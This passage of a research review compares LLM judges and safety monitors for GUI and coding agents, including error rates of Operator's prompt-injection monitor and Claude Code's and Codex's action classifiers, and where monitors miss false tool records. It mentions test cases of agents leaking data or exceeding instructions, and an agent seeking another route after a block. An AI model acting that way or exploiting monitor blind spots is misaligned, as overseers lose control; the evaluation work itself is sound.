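| GPT-5 mini | 5 | 12 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 16 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 13 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 27 | 0.51 |

One table in the paper puts the human pass rate at 35.2%, but the other figures fit only 52 successful runs, or 40.6%.

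GPT-5.4 has the lowest kappa because it rejected half of the successful runs. It would still be the best of the six for selecting training data, where missed faults do the most harm. Of the 26 runs it passed, 25 were successful, compared with 44 of 50 for GPT-5.4 Mini. GPT-5.4 Mini is clearly better for alerting a developer to faults, since 90% of its rejections were right, compared with 74% for GPT-5.4.

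The same model looks completely different in Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), *CUA-Universe*. They use GPT-5.4 to pick training runs in which an agent operates desktop programs through both the interface and typed commands. It reads up to 15 screenshots and gives each run a score between 0 and 1, and a run with at least 0.75 is accepted. Three annotators, who did not know the scores, labelled 480 accepted runs and 480 rejected ones:

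| Human label | Accepted by the judge | Rejected by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Full success | 475 | 25 |
| Partial success | 5 | 406 |
| Failure | 0 | 49 |

The precision was 99.0%, so 1% of the accepted runs contained missed faults. All of these runs were partial successes. The 1% is an estimate with an interval of about 0.4% to 2.4%, not an upper bound as the paper states.

Shi and colleagues also report a "false-negative rate" of 5.2%, meaning that 25 of the 480 runs the judge rejected were successes. A false-alarm rate would be the share of all successful runs that the judge rejected, which depends on how many runs it accepts. In one test it accepted 51%, which puts the false-alarm rate at about 5% too. If it had accepted only 10% of runs, with the same error rates among accepted and rejected runs, it would have rejected nearly a third of all the successes.

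GPT-5.4 thus wrongly rejected 52% of successful runs in one study and about 5% in the other. The studies differ in both the instructions and the evidence they give the judge. The prompt in *iOSWorld* requires a yes or no on whether the agent "fully and completely" achieved the goal, while a score with a threshold leaves room for small doubts. Shi and colleagues also tell the judge to treat command output as authoritative for tasks that produce a file. No experiment separates the two explanations, but under either one, the results don't show that GPT-5.4 is a strict judge in general.

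A judge may agree with people less often on one controller's runs than on another's. GPT-5.4 Mini agreed with people on 89% of Opus's runs in *iOSWorld*, but on only 75% of 32 runs by Gemini 3 Flash and 81% of 32 runs by GPT-5.4 Mini itself. In those 64 runs, it passed 5 of 36 failed runs and rejected 9 of 28 successful ones. It did not seem to favour OpenAI's agents, since a Gemini judge passed slightly more of their runs than GPT-5.4 Mini did.

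Even the result for Opus may not apply to the benchmark's published scores. The judge passed 69 of 133 tasks in the main results but only 50 of the 128 runs that people labelled, so either the two sets of runs must be largely different or the judge must have changed in between.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the base rate, and faulty runs are common in all of these studies. The last column below applies each judge's error rates to a set in which 5% of runs are faulty:

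| Study and judge | Faults missed | Sound runs flagged | Precision with 5% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | 1% | 5% | About 50% |
| Shayegani and colleagues, o4-mini with tree, blind pursuit | 0% | 17% | 24% |
| *iOSWorld*, GPT-5.4 Mini | 8% | 15% | 24% |
| *iOSWorld*, GPT-5.4 | 1% | 52% | 9% |

These judges miss few faults, and their false alarms are the larger problem. At best, about half of the alarms would be real.

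Agreement depends at least as much on the type of question as on the model. In *iOSWorld*, the judge agreed with people on all 27 criteria about a tap or a selection, but disagreed on 15% of those about whether the agent had reported something correctly. People also have more room to disagree with each other on the reporting criteria. On tasks in a single app, all three of the judge's mistakes were runs it wrongly passed. On tasks across several apps, which are longer, all five were runs it wrongly failed.

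A rubric can settle some of these questions in advance, but it also determines what counts as a fault. Nam and colleagues found that an agent running on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 83% of its tasks when they measured only task success, but in 49% when its answer also had to rest on evidence it had seen. A judge applying the first standard would therefore pass about a third of all runs that the second standard counts as faulty, however well it read the screenshots.

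It is hard to tell how far judges have improved, because the tests differ. The 2026 figures are far better than GPT-4o mini's precision on side effects in Lù and colleagues' 2025 tests, but they come from easier questions about other runs. A newer model is not always the better judge even on the same runs. On the 128 runs in *iOSWorld*, GPT-5.4 rejected more than twice as many successful runs as the older and smaller GPT-5 mini.

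## Failures reported from released agents

Most of the studies above tested monitors on recorded runs and assumed that the records were accurate. A released agent's record comes from its tools, which are the code that captures the screen, carries out the controller's commands and reports whether they worked. Errors in this code can mislead both the controller and the monitor about what happened. Shao, Liu and colleagues collected such failures from 40 open-source projects whose agents operate websites, desktop programs or phone apps (*Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, 2026).

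### From 2,000 reports to 335 failures

The 40 projects had about 2,000 issue reports from users and developers. The researchers removed reports about installation problems or ambiguous requests, then filtered the rest with keywords, GPT-4o and finally their own reading, which left 208 candidates. Half of these were closed, and for those the researchers read the discussion and any resulting code changes. For the open ones, they wrote 62 tasks meant to reproduce the problems and ran each task 20 times. They confirmed 99 failures, each supported by several kinds of evidence of the same mistake in a tool.

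The researchers then looked for each of these 99 mistakes in the other 39 projects and tried to reproduce it there. This added 236 failures, so about 70% of the final 335 did not come from a confirmed report, which suggests that many failures go unreported. This method also makes the share of each type hard to interpret, because a mistake that is easy to find in other projects' code adds more cases.

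The 335 failures don't show how often agents fail, because nobody counted the successful runs. The researchers' 1,240 test runs can't show how often agents fail in ordinary use either, because the tasks came from known problems.

Reports also depend on users noticing that something went wrong. In 119 of the 335 failures, the agent did the wrong thing without crashing or being stopped by an error. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), which studies issue reports about other agent software, describes failures that users could notice only by comparing the agent's claims with its log of tool calls. Crashes made up 79% of the reports it analysed for LangChain, a library for building agents, but only 2% for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, so the mix of reported failures varies greatly between products.

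Timing problems are probably underrepresented, since Shao and colleagues excluded failures that appeared in only a few runs because of an unstable environment. A screenshot taken slightly too early, for example, may cause a failure only when the computer is slow. Their figures imply about 11 failures in which a tool reported a result too soon.

### What a monitor could notice

Shao and colleagues assign each failure to the earliest phase in which something broke:

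| Phase | Failures | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Observing the screen | 88 | The tool reports something that isn't there, picks the wrong target or leaves out part of the screen's state |
| Choosing a tool call | 104 | The agent repeats itself without progress, overloads the model with data or carries on at a page that requires a human |
| Acting | 82 | The tool can't read the command, changes its meaning or runs it before the program is ready |
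| Reporting the result | 61 | The tool reports success too early or treats a lost session as a working one |

They did not run a monitor on these failures, but their descriptions are detailed enough to work out what one could have noticed. The table takes one failure from each phase:

| Failure | Log alone | Screenshots before and after | Files or application data |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-browser reports that it saved a file but never wrote it | Only if no save action appears | Probably not | Yes |
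| computer_use_ootb takes a screenshot, which closes the menu it has just opened, and opens the menu again indefinitely | Yes, from the repetition | Yes, but the menu may look broken | Little help |
| autoMate scrolls 500 pixels when the controller asked for 200 | Only if the log includes the command as sent | Perhaps | No |
| cua reports that a key press succeeded before the screen has changed | No | No, and a false alarm is likely | Yes, if the key press changed any data |

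The repeated menu is the easiest failure to catch. A monitor that reads several steps of the log can detect it without images, and so could a simple counter of repeated actions. But a monitor that judges one step at a time, like GERALLT's, might see only a click followed by a closed menu and report a software defect.

How easily the monitor can detect the scrolling failure depends on what the log contains. A log of the controller's commands would show a request to scroll 200 pixels and a successful result. The screenshots show the page moving in the right direction, so the monitor would have to estimate the distance or notice that the agent had skipped some content. A log of what the tool sent to the operating system would show the mistake directly.

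In another observation-phase failure, a monitor could notice the problem and still blame the wrong program. ByteDance's UI-TARS-desktop keeps a small transparent status window on the screen while it works. When a user asked it to send a greeting on WhatsApp, it typed the message correctly and clicked where it saw the "Send" button, but the operating system delivered the click to the status window and the message was never sent.

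The unsent message would probably still be visible in the next screenshot. But the log would show a completed click, and a mark at its coordinates would sit on "Send". Gao et al. and Lee et al. use such marks to catch missed clicks, but here the mark would make WhatsApp's button look broken. To identify the cause correctly, the monitor would need to know which window had received the click.

### When both models receive the same false record

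A monitor receives only what the tools captured, not the screen itself. If a click on a "Next" button is logged as successful but the screenshots before and after it are identical, the button may be broken, or the program may have responded just after the second screenshot. If the rest of the record is the same in both cases, the monitor can't tell which happened.

Let q be the share of such records that come from a real defect. Then

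highest possible accuracy = max(q, 1 − q).

If q is 0.3, the most accurate policy is to always answer "okay", which is right 70% of the time and misses every defect. A stronger model can't be more accurate with the same input.

The status in the log may not depend on the action's result. In Skyvern, an agent that operates websites, one piece of code performs an action and then returns "completed = True" without checking the page again. Every action that reaches this return statement therefore receives the same status, whether or not it had any effect.

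*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) distinguishes two timing problems. Let s(t) be the screen at time t. The agent sees the screen o = s(t₀), thinks, and performs action a at the later time t₁. Let v(a, s) be 1 if the action is valid on screen s and 0 if it isn't. The action is stale if

v(a, o) = 1 but v(a, s(t₁)) = 0.

A valid action can become invalid if the screen changes while the agent is thinking. For example, a banner may appear and push a button down just before the click. An observation is premature if the tool captures the screen after an action but before the display has settled, as happened with cua.

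A premature observation gives the monitor a false view of the result. After a stale action, the monitor may see the result correctly, but the earlier screenshot shows the click landing in the correct place, so the program looks at fault. An additional screenshot from the moment of the click would help the monitor attribute the fault, and a later one would help when the program responds slowly.

Watching continuously does not automatically help the controller. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026), which presents a test bed for timing failures, points out that the agent can still act on old information if a new screenshot affects only its next decision. To avoid this, the agent has to check a pending action against the current screen before carrying it out.

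Some errors persist no matter how often the monitor checks. In Clevrr-Computer, a tool always reports a screen size of 1920 × 1080, regardless of the real size. A monitor that calls the same tool again will get the same wrong result. To catch such errors, it needs a source that doesn't depend on the faulty tool, such as the separate mailbox check in SpecOps.

### Checking the tools before any run

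Because these failures originate in code, a developer can look for them without running the agent. Shao and colleagues built a static checker, MALVAGUARD, that finds places where the code interacts with a model or an interface, then looks for the safeguard each one needs. For example, code should check the screen before reporting a click as successful, and MALVAGUARD issues a warning if it finds no such check nearby.

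The researchers tested it on 20 other projects, for which they had compiled a list of 112 real defects from issue reports, code changes and test runs. MALVAGUARD flagged 497 places in the code and grouped them into 150 reports:

| | On the list of defects | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 86 | 64 |
| Not reported | 26 | |

Its precision was therefore 57.3% and its recall 76.8%. The list may be incomplete, so some of the 64 apparent false alarms could be previously undiscovered defects, and the true recall could be lower.

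MALVAGUARD found every listed defect in four categories, including commands in the wrong format and excessive data sent to the model. In these categories, the missing safeguard belongs beside the relevant code. MALVAGUARD did worse when the safeguard could be in another file. It correctly flagged Skyvern's automatic "completed = True" as a defect, but wrongly flagged a short pause after an Escape key press. The pause was part of a recovery routine that returned control to the model if the attempt failed.

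These rates aren't comparable with a monitor's because MALVAGUARD checks pieces of code and a developer deals with each report once, whereas a monitor may raise the same false alarm in every run. MALVAGUARD can't determine whether a defect affected a particular run, but it can find the code that produces a false record. A monitor reading that record may have no way to detect that it is false.

### Monitors in released products

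Some companies have published error rates for the monitors in their own agents. These monitors mostly check for dangerous or unauthorised actions, or for attacks on the agent, rather than for failed clicks.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a monitor for Operator, an agent that uses a web browser through screenshots. The monitor looks for prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a web page or email to divert the agent from the user's task. If it detects a possible injection, it pauses the run and asks the user what to do. OpenAI (2025) kept the same monitor when it moved Operator to its o3 model.

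Two other monitors work in coding agents, which mainly run commands instead of clicking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides whether Claude Code may carry out an action. A quick first stage flags suspicious actions, and a second stage reasons about them before blocking any. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reviewer for Codex. The reviewer judges only requests to act outside the sandbox, a restricted area where Codex can normally work without asking. In the paper's illustration of typical use, it reviews 720 of 10,000 actions.

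| Monitor | False alarms | Missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 0.34% of 13,704 screens from normal use | 1 of 77 attacks from sessions in which testers tried to break the agent |
| Claude Code, real actions | 0.4% of 10,000 actions by employees' agents | 17% of 52 actions that employees had refused or someone had flagged later |
| Claude Code, synthetic actions | | 5.7% of 1,000 attempts to leak data |
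| Codex | 0.9% of requests that users had approved | 9.7% of synthetic cases in which the agent exceeded its instructions |

The false-alarm rates are much lower than in most of the studies above, probably in part because most everyday actions are obviously harmless. Even so, if one action in 1,000 were dangerous, about 17% of the actions blocked by Claude Code's classifier would be dangerous. To reduce the disruption from false alarms, Anthropic lets Claude look for another approach after a block. Claude Code calls in the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

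Operator's monitor had a precision of 90% on its attack test, which implies about eight false alarms for 76 attacks caught. If the 77 attacks had been mixed in with the 13,704 normal screens, the 46 false alarms on those screens would have lowered precision to 62%. The false alarm rate is per screen, so a 30-screen task would have about a 10% chance of at least one unnecessary pause if the errors were independent, though they probably cluster on particular pages.

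How each company chose its dangerous cases affects the number of missed faults. OpenAI raised the Operator monitor's recall from 79% to 99% in one day after testers found new attacks, but recall may be lower on attacks the monitor hasn't encountered. Anthropic's 52 real cases include only actions that somebody noticed, and with so few cases, the 17% has a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases because dangerous actions were too rare in OpenAI's internal use, but synthetic cases may be easier or harder than real ones.

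Human approval isn't a reliable standard either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary approval requests. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But if users approve requests this readily, some of the "false alarms" in the Codex test may have been correct.

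The same article compares real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm in all sessions. Users who choose manual approval may also do different work from those who use the classifier.

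The monitors also differ in how much of the record they read. Operator's monitor reads the screen, while Claude Code's classifier reads the user's messages and the proposed actions but not Claude's explanations or tool output. Anthropic found that adding these made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a critic for Chrome's agent that likewise receives only information about the proposed action and no unfiltered page content. The paper gives no error rates. A false tool report can't mislead these two monitors directly, but they can't detect it either.

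OpenAI relies mainly on the user to handle ordinary mistakes. Before adding safeguards, it ran Operator on 100 tasks resembling expected use and found 13 errors, eight of them easy to reverse. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. This result is closer to a failure rate per run than anything in the issue reports, but the sample is small (the 95% interval is about 8% to 21%) and OpenAI chose the tasks.

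OpenAI then trained Operator to ask for confirmation before important actions, which it did in 92% of the cases that required it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) takes the same approach. It lists automated monitors as a defence against prompt injections, and user confirmation and supervision as the defences against mistakes. Confirmation can stop an email to the wrong person, but it can't reveal that an approved action failed, because it happens before the action. In the WhatsApp example, a user or an action classifier would have been right to approve the click on "Send", and the message still wouldn't have gone out.
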